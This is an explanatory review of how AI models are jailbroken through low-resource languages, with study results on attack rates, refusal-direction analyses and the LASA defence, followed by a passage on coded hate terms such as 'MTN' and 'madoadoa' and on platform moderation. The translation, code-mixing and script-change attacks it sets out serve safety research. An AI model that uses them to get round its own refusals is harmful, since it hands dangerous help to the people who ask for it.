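In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of a set of harmful requests in English but gave harmful answers to just over half of the same requests in Zulu. Machine translation was enough to jailbreak the model, meaning to get it to carry out requests that its safety training should make it refuse. In later tests, small models still answered most harmful requests in some low-resource languages, while at least one leading model gave more safe answers in Hausa than in English.

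### The first tests, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated AdvBench's 520 openly harmful English requests into 12 languages, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English. People sorted the answers by whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it, or written something unclear, such as nonsense. Only answers that engaged with the request counted as successful attacks.

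| Languages | Successful attacks in each language | Average | Success in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29%, Guarani 16% | 35% | 79% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13%, Thai 10%, Hebrew 7%, Ukrainian 2% | 8% | 22% |
| High-resource | Hindi 7%, Arabic 4%, Mandarin 3%, Italian 1% | 3% | 11% |
| English | 1% | 1% | n/a |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages. Combining languages raises the figure because different requests succeed in different languages. Suppose that of ten requests, numbers 1 to 5 succeed in Zulu and numbers 4 to 7 in Scots Gaelic. The separate rates are 50% and 40%, but the combined rate is 70%. The combined rate estimates what a persistent attacker could achieve by trying several languages. A Zulu speaker who asked once would get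 a harmful answer 53% of the time.

Comparing the groups is still fair because each has four languages. But people often compare the 79% with "under 15%" for other languages, which is the figure for each high- or mid-resource language alone. The combined figure for the four high-resource languages is 11%.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is safe. About two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because the model named the language or translated the request instead of answering it.

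*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the other early study, introduced a test set called MultiJail. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, which avoided machine translation errors in the questions. GPT-4 judged the answers after they were machine-translated into English. In a pilot with 15 requests in 30 languages, its judgments had agreed closely with human judgments (a kappa of 0.86).

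ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of requests in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and to 14.9% in the low-resource languages Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For GPT-4 the rates were 3.6% and 10.2%. The common claim that low-resource languages produce roughly three times as many unsafe answers comes from these results. Trying the same request in several languages raises the chance of an unsafe answer. GPT-4's average rate across all nine languages was 6%, but 27% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of them.

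GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests in low-resource languages on MultiJail, compared with the average of 35% that Yong and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages. MultiJail classifies Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues classify it as mid-resource, and the same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 13% of the Bengali requests in both studies.

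Deng and colleagues also combined the requests with a well-known English jailbreak text. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose to 28% in English and an average of 41% in the other languages, and it depended much less on how much data was available for each language.

### Small models in 2026

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) searched about 1,500 records and reviewed the 50 most relevant studies. They found a persistent gap in safety between English and low-resource languages, and few safety tests for African languages. They also warn that training a model further on harmless text in a new language can weaken its refusals. A team that adapts a model to Hausa, for example, could make it less safe without meaning to. Many of the experiments they review used small or older models, so the review is better evidence that the gap persists than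 of its size in the newest models.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) built one of the most detailed recent tests. They took 385 AdvBench requests and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, changing only the harmful phrase. They put both into 18 languages, in four forms: a plain translation, a mixture with English, a different script, and a translation that had passed through English and back. The languages fall into four tiers by how much data they have, from English and Spanish in the highest to Yoruba and Guaraní in the lowest.

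Given plain translations of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% in the top language tier and more than 70% in the bottom two. It complied with 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model of similar size, complied with roughly 35% in the bottom tier but 95% in Swahili. Requests that mixed languages got past refusals at moderate to high rates in every tier.

These rates may be too high. The researchers used a guard model called WildGuard to identify refusals and counted every other coherent answer as a success, which would include answers to misunderstood questions. TukaBench, the African test that counted off-target answers separately, found many of them even in a leading 2026 model, so small models could often be misunderstanding questions in Yoruba.

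*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. When the models could answer freely, almost every attack succeeded, but the study counted any answer without a refusal as a success. Most of the prompts put typical jailbreak wording around a harmless task based on Wikipedia text, so an attack could count as successful even if the model produced nothing dangerous.

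The benchmark also includes some harmful requests. When models had to answer these in a fixed format, listed unsafe words or a planted marker appeared in 2% or less of most models' answers, but in 39% of answers from Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages. This measure is also rough, since a harmful answer may contain none of the listed words. Lemofouet and colleagues cite IndicJR as evidence that safety declines as languages have less data, but its main scores can't support that because they range only from 0.72 to 0.84 across the languages tested, mostly concern harmless tasks, and don't cover English.

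### Larger models, and cases where English did no better

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test in 2025. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

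Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap was much smaller than in Minionese, but this exercise used larger models, languages that mostly had more data, and some harmless prompts. Models did worst on prompts that tried to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered only about half of these acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the failures.

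On privacy, the two models gave acceptable answers less often in English than in other languages. The English share was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. Cases where only the Cantonese answer was acceptable were as common as cases where only the English one was, although the Cantonese test covered just privacy and intellectual property.

The exercise also tested the kind of AI judge that most of these studies use. The judge's verdicts differed from the human annotators' for 19% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Other studies may undercount harmful answers for the same reason.

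Developers' own reports on their strongest models cover fewer low-resource languages. In April, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card, the model responded harmlessly to 97.8% of requests that broke the rules, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Results varied much more by subject, and the model failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances. These results are reassuring for several hundred million speakers of Hindi and Arabic, but they don't cover languages such as Amharic or Burmese. They also predate newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes.

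Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three leading models in Hausa. Their 60 requests concern threats familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade firearms. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. Each request appeared in both languages with four different time framings, so each model received 240 prompts per language.

| Model | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hausa |
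|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% |

Only GPT-5.1 did clearly worse in Hausa. The difference for Gemini is only 6 answers, and the 18 extra safe answers from Claude could partly be due to chance. How a request was framed in time mattered more than its language: the share of safe answers ranged from 16% to 57% across the four framings. Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more in Hausa because it is less certain what the request means, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused more of everything in Hausa would look safer on this test while being less useful to Hausa speakers.

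Minionese found a stranger exception when the researchers changed the script. Qwen2.5 7B complied with requests in Yoruba 38 percentage points less often than in English, and in Scottish Gaelic 44 points less often. For a 44-point gap, the English rate must have been at least 44%. Qwen refused most plain requests in high-resource languages, so the comparison is presumably with English in an altered script too. The result is weak evidence of how the model treats people who write these languages normally.

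### Failing to recognize harm or failing to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may not have recognized the harm, or it may have recognized it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same either way, but the fix depends on the cause. A model that can't tell harmful from harmless requests in Amharic needs to learn more Amharic, while one that can may only need its refusal behavior adjusted.

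In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) examined the internals of three small open models, using harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, including ten high-resource and six low-resource languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The table shows each model's refusal rate for harmful requests.

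| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high-resource languages (average) | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 38.6% | 86.2% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 9.8% | 72.7% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 40.2% | 54.9% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 20.8% | 66.6% |

Qwen's result in Yoruba looks better than its others because the model refused requests almost regardless of their content, including 39.8% of the harmless ones. A test like the Hausa one therefore needs harmless requests too.

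As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues used these as follows:

1. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that points from harmless to harmful.
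2. They gave every request a harmfulness score, *s* = *h* · *v*, which measures how far its activations *h* lie along that direction.
3. They removed the direction from the activations while the models answered harmful requests in high-resource languages. At the most affected layers, refusals fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore affects refusal as well as correlating with harm.
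4. They scored the requests in the low-resource languages using the same direction.

The scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

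However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. As an invented example, suppose a model tends to refuse requests that score above 5. In English, a harmful request scores 8 and a harmless one 2, so the model refuses only the harmful one. In Amharic, the same requests score 4 and 1. The harmful request still scores higher, but not high enough for the model to refuse it. When Aziz and colleagues raised the scores by adding the direction to the activations, the models refused more harmful requests, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

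The researchers then built a repair that doesn't require retraining the model. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label each request harmful or harmless, with a threshold adjusted for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The system adds the direction if the request is labeled harmful and removes it otherwise. Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, the repaired models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. In Amharic, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, but it still answered about two-thirds of them.

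Of the remaining failures, 94% in Gemma occurred because the classifier had labelled a harmful request harmless, while 68% in Qwen occurred even though the classifier was right and the system had added the direction. The paper's title therefore claims more than its evidence supports. The researchers conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, and that failure to act on that information is the larger part of the problem in these three models.

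### The Minionese evidence

Ifebi and colleagues also examined activations in three models, including the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Their results support Aziz and colleagues' account for third-tier languages, such as Turkish and Hindi. In these languages, simple classifiers trained on the activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC of at least 0.85, even when the models complied. The models still represented the harm, but the signal wasn't strong enough to produce a refusal.

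The problem was different in the lowest tier. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than guessing in the later layers of all three models. The main refusal direction also barely separated harmful from harmless requests in this tier. Adjusting a threshold cannot restore that distinction if it has disappeared from the activations.

The two studies disagree most directly about Yoruba, for which Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in the same Llama and Qwen models. One possible reason is that they took their scores from a middle layer, where the distinction may still exist, while the collapse in Minionese is clearest in later layers. The requests also differ. Each harmless request in Minionese copies a harmful one except for the harmful phrase, so a classifier has to pick up the meaning of that phrase. The requests that Aziz and colleagues used aren't matched this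 way, so some of the separation they found could come from differences in subject or style.

Machine translation may also have removed the difference. If Google Translate garbled the harmful phrase in Yoruba, the models had nothing harmful to detect. Yoruba speakers could check this by reading the translated pairs.

Aziz and colleagues have better evidence about causes, because they showed that changing the activations changed the refusals. The Minionese analysis is correlational, as its researchers acknowledge, but its matched pairs are a stricter test of whether a model has understood the harmful part of a request. Together, the studies suggest that many jailbreaks in languages a model reads fairly well succeed because the model recognizes the harm but does not refuse. As its grasp of the language gets worse, failure to recognize the harm becomes a more important cause. Both studies used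 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 probably read more low-resource languages well enough to recognize the harm and still not refuse, but nobody has published the same measurements for them.

### LASA, a defence trained on three languages

If a model represents the meaning of a harmful Swahili request, its developers might teach it to refuse without any Swahili safety data. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a three-stage method, using training examples only in English, Chinese and Korean.

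1. **Find the layer where meaning matters most.** The researchers put the same requests into several languages and looked at how the activations group together at each layer. In early and late layers, requests in the same language lie close together. In a middle layer, requests with the same meaning do, whatever their language. The researchers measured both kinds of grouping with a silhouette score, which is higher when items lie closer to their own group than to others. They chose the layer where the score for meaning exceeded the score for language by the most. In Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 14 of 32.
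2. **Train a small classifier on that layer.** It learns to label requests as harmful or benign from their activations while the model itself stays unchanged. It has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model.
3. **Train the model to use the classifier's output.** The model learns from examples of good and bad answers, and receives the classifier's signal along with each request. It learns to refuse when the signal indicates harm.

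The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two sets of requests, MultiJail and HarmBench. It compares LASA with the best of six ordinary training methods that used the same three languages. The best method differs from cell to cell because the researchers did not choose one in advance.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: untreated / best ordinary method / LASA | Qwen2.5 7B: untreated / best ordinary method / LASA |
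|---|---|---|
| Average of ten languages | 24.7% / 4.4% / 2.8% | 18.8% / 7.0% / 4.1% |
| Bengali | 52% / 12% / 11% | 39.5% / 13% / 10.5% |
| Swahili | 52% / 22% / 12% | 71% / 50.5% / 19% |

Most of LASA's advantage is in Swahili. In Bengali, ordinary training on English, Chinese and Korean did almost as well, so some safety training carries over to languages the developers left out. The choice of layer also matters. When the researchers attached the classifier to Llama's last layer, average attack success was 8.0%, higher than with the best ordinary method.

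LASA didn't reduce the models' average scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation. Those tests don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as a Swahili speaker's question about how to report a threat.

The method also depends on how well the model already handles a language. In Qwen models, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general Swahili test scores, then levelled off. LASA would therefore probably help little in a language where the model no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, as Ifebi and colleagues report for Yoruba. Yang and colleagues tested Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but not Burmese or any of the Ethiopian languages.

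### What jailbreak tests can show about coded hate

Almost all of these tests start from explicitly harmful English requests, so, like translated tests of filters, they don't measure whether a model understands local coded speech. A model that refuses these requests in Burmese may still not know a local code such as "west gate".

Hate speech is also a small part of these tests, or absent from them. The joint government exercise tested privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override instructions. The harmful requests in IndicJR concern chemical and biological dangers and illicit access. The Hausa requests are local, but they describe their subjects openly. The study that asked models for hateful text about Ethiopians used only English.

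A high jailbreak rate in a language is equally poor evidence that a model can't detect hate in that language. The models that Aziz and colleagues studied often separated harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where they rarely refused. Such a model might do reasonably well if a moderator asked it to classify a post rather than answer a request.

Coded language would also test a different part of the mechanism, because the harmfulness direction comes from openly harmful requests. If a model has never learned that "junta" came to mean any Tigrayan, a request that uses the word this way will probably score close to an ordinary sentence about a military government. Raising the scores of harmful requests would then not help, because the model would treat this one as harmless. This could happen even in a language the model handles perfectly, as with "Suédois" in French.

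The nearest evidence is a test by Yang and colleagues that used emojis. When the emojis closely matched the meaning of the harmful words, LASA cut the attack success rate on the model from 29% to 3%. When a reader had to infer the meaning, LASA cut the rate only from 33% to 11%, and one ordinary training method did better, at 4%. The researchers acknowledge that LASA struggles when harm is only implied. Emojis are an imperfect stand-in for a local code because a reader can often work them out without knowing a community's history.

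A direct test would need native speakers to write three requests using the same word: one openly hateful, one that depends on the coded meaning, and one that uses the word innocently. Researchers could then record each request's harmfulness score and whether the model refused it. If the coded request scored as low as the innocent one, the model would have failed to detect the coded meaning. If it scored as high as the openly hateful one and the model still complied, the model would have detected the harm but failed to refuse.

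## Word lists, moderators and tool builders who know the local language

During South Sudan's civil war, some people used "MTN", the name of a mobile phone company, to mean the Dinka, the country's largest ethnic group. Without that context, a moderator or language model would treat a post using the code as being about phones, but anyone who knew the code could explain it in a sentence or two. Researchers have collected such explanations in lexicons, which list hateful or inflammatory terms with their meanings and contexts of use. Platforms also hire moderators who speak local languages, but often assign them posts from countries whose slang and politics the moderators don't know.

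### "MTN" in South Sudan and "madoadoa" in Kenya

South Sudan's civil war began in December 2013 between supporters of President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and those of Riek Machar, a Nuer. *Social Media and Conflict in South Sudan*, published in December 2016 by the peacebuilding organization PeaceTech Lab, traces the use of "MTN" as a code word for Dinka to the phone company's slogan, "Everywhere you go". Speakers used it to suggest that the Dinka were taking over other communities' land. People on the road between Juba and Yei reportedly stopped vehicles and asked drivers whether they had any "MTN" on board. An MTN with "no service available" could mean an unarmed Dinka who would be easy to attack, but a customer with a bad connection might write the same words.

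The Kenyan example comes from *Hatelex*, a list the National Cohesion and Integration Commission published four months before the August 2022 election. Kenya set up the commission after the violence that followed the 2007 election, when people used words such as "madoadoa" to incite attacks.

| | "MTN" | "Madoadoa" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | A mobile phone company | Spots or dots |
| Coded meaning | Dinka people | Ethnic outsiders in an area where another community predominates |
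| Main users | Rebels and people from the Equatoria region | Candidates and supporters of the locally dominant party |
| Reason for listing it | It stirs fear of the Dinka and helps attackers identify them | It can incite one community against another |
| Suggested alternatives | "Dinka", "South Sudanese", "neighbours" | None |

Both documents therefore confirm the coded meanings. A second South Sudanese lexicon, *Social Media and Conflict in South Sudan II* (lead author Ferroggiaro), goes further and states that "MTN" led directly to violence. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that attackers used the word to pick out Dinka travellers. Without it, they might have used another word and attacked them anyway.

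### How researchers compile a lexicon

For the first South Sudanese lexicon, PeaceTech Lab emailed a survey to more than 300 people in the country and abroad. Too few replied, so the team also held face-to-face sessions in the United States, Kenya and South Sudan, and ended up with just over 80 responses. Contacts at aid organizations had warned that naming people who spread hate speech could put respondents in danger. The survey therefore asked only about the words: what they meant, why they were inflammatory, where people had seen them, and what someone with a genuine grievance could say instead.

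The second lexicon, which covers 2017 and 2018, used a different process:

1. **Monitoring.** Teams of three or four South Sudanese from different communities searched online posts for inflammatory terms.
2. **Local validation.** South Sudanese participants at workshops in Nairobi checked whether people really used the terms and whether they were harmful. They also added history, context and missing words.
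3. **Expert review.** South Sudanese advisers corrected the draft and ranked the terms by how common they were and how likely to incite violence.
4. **Alternatives.** Monitors, workshop participants and advisers suggested less inflammatory wording.

Validation matters because a small team can misread a term. Ferroggiaro acknowledges that the second lexicon drew on far fewer observers than the first, and that this could have biased its definitions.

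The suggested alternatives vary in quality. "Kokora", a Bari word for division, recalls the expulsion of other groups from Equatoria in 1983. The lexicons reasonably suggest "federalism" for people who only want more local autonomy. But for "1991", the year Nuer forces massacred Dinka civilians in Bor, one of the first lexicon's suggestions is "misunderstanding between SPLM separatists", which replaces an inflammatory reference to the massacre with a euphemism.

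The Kenyan commission consulted more people, with 523 survey respondents and 187 focus group participants, but its word list is less detailed. The list has about two dozen terms in English, Swahili, Sheng (a youth language based on Swahili), Kikuyu, Meru and Kalenjin. Most have a sentence or two of explanation, and none has an example post.

### Old entries, innocent uses and political misuse

The first South Sudanese lexicon came out two months after attackers killed at least 31 people on buses in Equatoria. The workshops for the second lexicon took place in October 2018, a month after the main parties signed a peace agreement. "MTN" rose from fifth in the first lexicon to first in the second, but the earlier lexicon ranked terms only by how often survey respondents mentioned them, so the change doesn't prove that the word had become more common.

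Many entries are also useless as keywords. The South Sudanese lists include "cow" and "1991", and the Kenyan list includes "kill" and "eliminate". A platform that removed every post containing these words would repeat Facebook's mistake with "kalar" in Myanmar on a much larger scale. The commission's chairman, Samuel Kobia, conceded in the foreword that people could use the listed terms innocently and that each use had to be judged in context.

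Publishing a coded term can teach it to new users or lead existing users to replace it. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission expected some speakers to "shun words that have been listed publicly" and promised regular updates. Neither organization measured whether its list had either effect.

The Kenyan list also led to a dispute about political speech. One entry, "hatupangwingwi", means roughly "no one can arrange us". The commission's definition describes communities that have long been outside the national leadership and no longer want to be, which is a political complaint rather than a threat. Nation's *Court quashes NCIC decision to ban 'hatupangwingwi' and 'watajua hawajui'* links the slogan to a song and to William Ruto, then the deputy president. But Shahid and colleagues' Swahili specialist described the same song as a successor to "madoadoa" in hate speech. Both accounts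 could be true, and a word list can't separate the political use from the hateful one.

A lawyers' organization challenged the listing of this slogan and of "watajua hawajui" (they will know that they do not know), arguing that the timing would help some political groups. Justice A. K. Ndung'u of the High Court of Kenya quashed both entries less than four weeks before the election because the commission had neither given public notice nor heard the people affected (*Republic v National Cohesion and Integration Commission*, 2022). Nation reported that the judge also ruled that the terms were not hate speech, but the published judgment is based on procedure and makes no finding of political bias. The case is therefore evidence that a government could misuse such a list, but it doesn't prove that Kenya's government did.

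It was also unclear what the list was for. On the day of its launch, *Hatupangwingwi, Mende, Chunga Kura among words declared as hate speech by NCIC* (Mbuthia, 2022) reported that using the words could lead to legal action. Nation's *Explaining Hatelex, a lexicon of hate speech terms in Kenya* defended the list as a record of how people used certain words that did not legally ban them. Kobia had promised to put people who used the terms on a "wall of shame". A list that helps moderators interpret a post threatens free speech much less than one that officials use to shame or prosecute people.

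### Do lexicons change moderation?

Some evidence suggests that lexicons help people monitor hate speech. According to The World's *Online fake news and hate speech are fueling tribal ‘genocide’* (2017), PeaceTech Lab's researchers saw a spike in posts that combined "MTN" with other hateful terms around the time of the bus attacks in October 2016. The spike helps confirm that "MTN" was used as a code word, but it could serve as a warning only if it came before the violence. CfA, which monitored the election in Kenya, reports in a project review (2022) that its analysts merged the commission's terms with their own in a database of 169 words and phrases. The review calls these lexicons "key in flagging content" on social media, though platforms still have to act on the flagged posts.

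There appear to be no published figures on how many moderation decisions either country's lists have changed. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) found that few companies seemed to adopt lexicons and tools developed by civil society groups and academics, even though caste-based and gender-based slurs were widespread. But Facebook's own slur list helped the company recognize the "taziki" pun, so a list can help when a platform maintains it and reviewers read the whole post.

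A language model could probably use a lexicon better than a keyword filter can. GPT-4 identified coded uses of English words with high precision when researchers had given it the words' possible meanings, and a lexicon entry for "MTN" contains the same kind of information. But someone still has to find the word first, and automatic searches for new codes have produced too many false suggestions to replace local people.

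### Who reviews which posts

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur work for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. Over 18 months they studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili (Kiswahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages. They worked with local organizations, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, and interviewed moderators, company staff, creators and activists.

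They found that companies often treated a language as if it were the same everywhere. Tunisian moderators reviewed posts from the Gulf, and companies expected a few Quechua speakers to handle varieties that can differ greatly. Some moderators assigned to Tamil posts saw only an English machine translation and weren't told the original language.

Elswah (2024) reports in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* that contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review Swahili from across East Africa. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania, but in Kenya it is more likely to mean "gay". A Kenyan moderator could therefore mistake a friendly Tanzanian remark for an insult. One former moderator described asking a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan, about unfamiliar Tanzanian expressions. The analyst told the moderator to make a decision and discuss it later in training. If the decision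 was wrong, the moderator's score went down.

Moderators also had little time to look anything up. They told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or risk losing income. Over an eight-hour day, that is 29 to 41 seconds per item.

The researchers found three ways of applying rules across countries:

| Approach | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules everywhere | Meta, X, YouTube | Easier to learn, and harder for governments to influence | Rules can miss local forms of abuse |
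| Some rules vary by region | TikTok | Can take account of local customs | Can enforce local restrictions on minorities and dissent, and moderators mix up the rules |
| Moderators from each country review its posts | JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform | Reviewers know the dialect and the politics | Expensive, and untested on a very large platform |

TikTok's moderators knew which country a post came from and applied different rules for Kenya and Tanzania. They allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a stimulant leaf, but removed such videos from Tanzania. The company still relied mostly on Kenyans to interpret Tanzanian Swahili, so adapting the rules did not solve the language problem.

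JamiiForums has about three million users a day and relies mainly on human moderators. Digital rights activists praised its decisions, which is evidence of a good reputation but doesn't show how often the decisions are wrong. The platform also removes posts automatically after several reports, and a moderator checks them afterwards. Organized groups could exploit this to take down posts they dislike, at least temporarily.

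### Outsourcing

Most of this work goes to contractors. Elswah and colleagues identified four that dominated the market for the languages they studied: Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix. They could not identify any contractors for Tamil.

Outsourcing helps explain why moderators are so badly matched to the posts they review. In Nairobi, outsourcing companies hired local people largely to avoid visa and immigration rules. Applicants for Swahili work had to pass an English test because the moderation rules were in English and some applicants would also review English posts. A former Meta moderator recalled reviewing posts from Norway, the United States and Zimbabwe. Interviewers asked applicants little about their knowledge of the region, and the training, which usually lasted two weeks, relied on Western examples.

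Changing contractors can also mean losing what moderators have learned. When Sama stopped working for Meta in 2023, more than 180 moderators lost their jobs. According to Elswah, Majorel briefly took over the contract but hired new staff instead of Sama's moderators. Some of Sama's moderators had learned terms such as "daytime hyena" during the Tigray war. Even a new moderator fluent in Amharic could have to learn those meanings from scratch.

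### Neglected hate and wrongful removals

Users in all four language groups complained both that platforms left up hate speech and that they removed legitimate posts.

| Language | Worried about hate speech | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 82% | 58% | 78% |
| Quechua | 77% | 42% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 77% | 41% | 62% |
| Swahili | 76% | 22% | 50% |

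These figures reflect users' experiences and opinions, so they don't measure how often platforms were wrong. Swahili speakers most often said platforms had removed their posts for breaking the rules, while two-thirds of Tamil speakers suspected an attempt to silence them. The survey covered only frequent users, and its answers don't show the language of each removed post.

In the interviews, one user said they had repeatedly reported abusive messages without success, then posted screenshots of them, which were removed. Former Quechua moderators said some abusive posts stayed up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent and so no rule clearly covered them. Tamil speakers said platforms ignored caste-based harassment, and they blamed this on rules written in the United States.

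Personal contacts sometimes worked better than official reports. A Tanzanian creator reported a Facebook account impersonating a relative, but it was still up a month later. After the creator emailed someone at Meta, the account was gone in less than two hours. People without such contacts can go through civil society groups, though layoffs at technology companies may have made this less reliable.

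### Is data really scarce?

Companies told the researchers that a lack of training data made it hard and expensive to build moderation tools for these languages. Shahid and colleagues argue that this explanation leaves out the companies' own choices. They interviewed 22 specialists in AI for the same four languages. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the languages, twelve worked in universities, and four worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

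They first argue that much of the data exists but platforms control it. People write millions of posts in Tamil and Swahili, yet outside researchers have less and less access to them. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and X and Reddit restricted access to their data. TikTok offered its research interface only to researchers in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said companies had become more protective of their data after the release of ChatGPT because they wanted it for their own language models.

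Company employees, by contrast, said they had easy access to posts, which seriously weakens the companies' explanation. The companies mostly lack labelled examples, which they could pay local people to produce. Restrictions on access explain why a university in Nairobi can't build a good filter, but they don't explain why Meta hasn't built one.

The second argument is about money. A former Meta employee said the safety team prioritized the United States because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. Small companies said large ones wanted their datasets and tools only for free, and a Quechua linguist said Google had proposed volunteer work. Local teams often can't pay people to label posts. Some Swahili researchers told Elswah they had used tools like ChatGPT instead, but a model that doesn't know a coded term will label posts containing it as harmless and pass on the mistake.

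Well-chosen annotators can catch coded insults that others miss. One team working on Tamil included feminist activists and survivors of harassment, who recognized "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burqa. Another annotator could easily have thought the word referred to badminton.

The third argument is that models built around English handle other languages badly even with more data. The Quechua word "rimanqakuma" (they will definitely speak) combines "rima-" (speak), "-nqa" (the future) and "-kuma" (emphasis). Software that splits words by how often letters occur together may cut it in the wrong places, so the model never learns what the parts mean. The Quechua linguist said a method based on grammar worked much better, but the study gives no figures.

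Shahid and colleagues trace all three problems to colonial rule, which suppressed many of these languages. That history helps explain why Quechua has so few digital texts, but less about why a company now chooses not to hire Tanzanians. Many of the people interviewed would also benefit from more funding and access, although the company employees, who had less reason to criticize their employers, often agreed with the others.

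### Could better multilingual models close the gap?

The opposing view is that companies need little local data because large models will transfer what they learn from other languages. Industry employees told Shahid and colleagues that their companies were prioritizing AI models over the linguistic methods they had used before. They also noted the benefit that people would not have to read as much distressing material.

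Some results support this view. In AfriHate's Yorùbá test, GPT-4o did far better than a small model fine-tuned on local posts, and LASA improved refusals in Swahili without any Swahili safety data. The interviewees' technical criticisms also concern small, older models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They warned of the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse at all of them. This happens because the model has limited capacity, so the much larger models of late 2026 should be less affected.

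Transfer works much less well for coded words. A model can learn from English that "madoadoa" means "spots", but not that Kenyan politicians used the word for ethnic outsiders. Text from elsewhere can even be misleading. An Arabic specialist at Meta said that models trained on Western news learned to associate "Allahu Akbar" (God is great) with terrorism, although Arabic speakers also use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow.

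Better models will therefore probably close much of the gap in language knowledge, and the argument that every language needs its own huge dataset looks weaker than it did a few years ago. Local people will still have to explain coded terms and check the results, but this may take far less data than training a classifier from scratch. Fuller instructions and a few example posts were enough to help Llama 3.3 with the vocabulary of the Incels forum, and a good lexicon could provide both for a local code.

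The entries would have to be ready while people were still using the codes, and the South Sudanese lexicons often came too late for that. Platforms could speed up the work by paying local researchers to update the entries and giving moderators a direct way to report new terms, so that answers don't take months, as they did for Ethiopian posts.

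## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

In January 2025 Meta cut back the software that searched for hateful posts and began to rely more on users to report them. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its reviewers' work and could adapt to regional code words. Meta has published test results for scams, fake celebrity accounts and sexual solicitation, but nothing showing how well the new systems recognize hate speech in any particular language.

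### The 2025 change and the fall in removals

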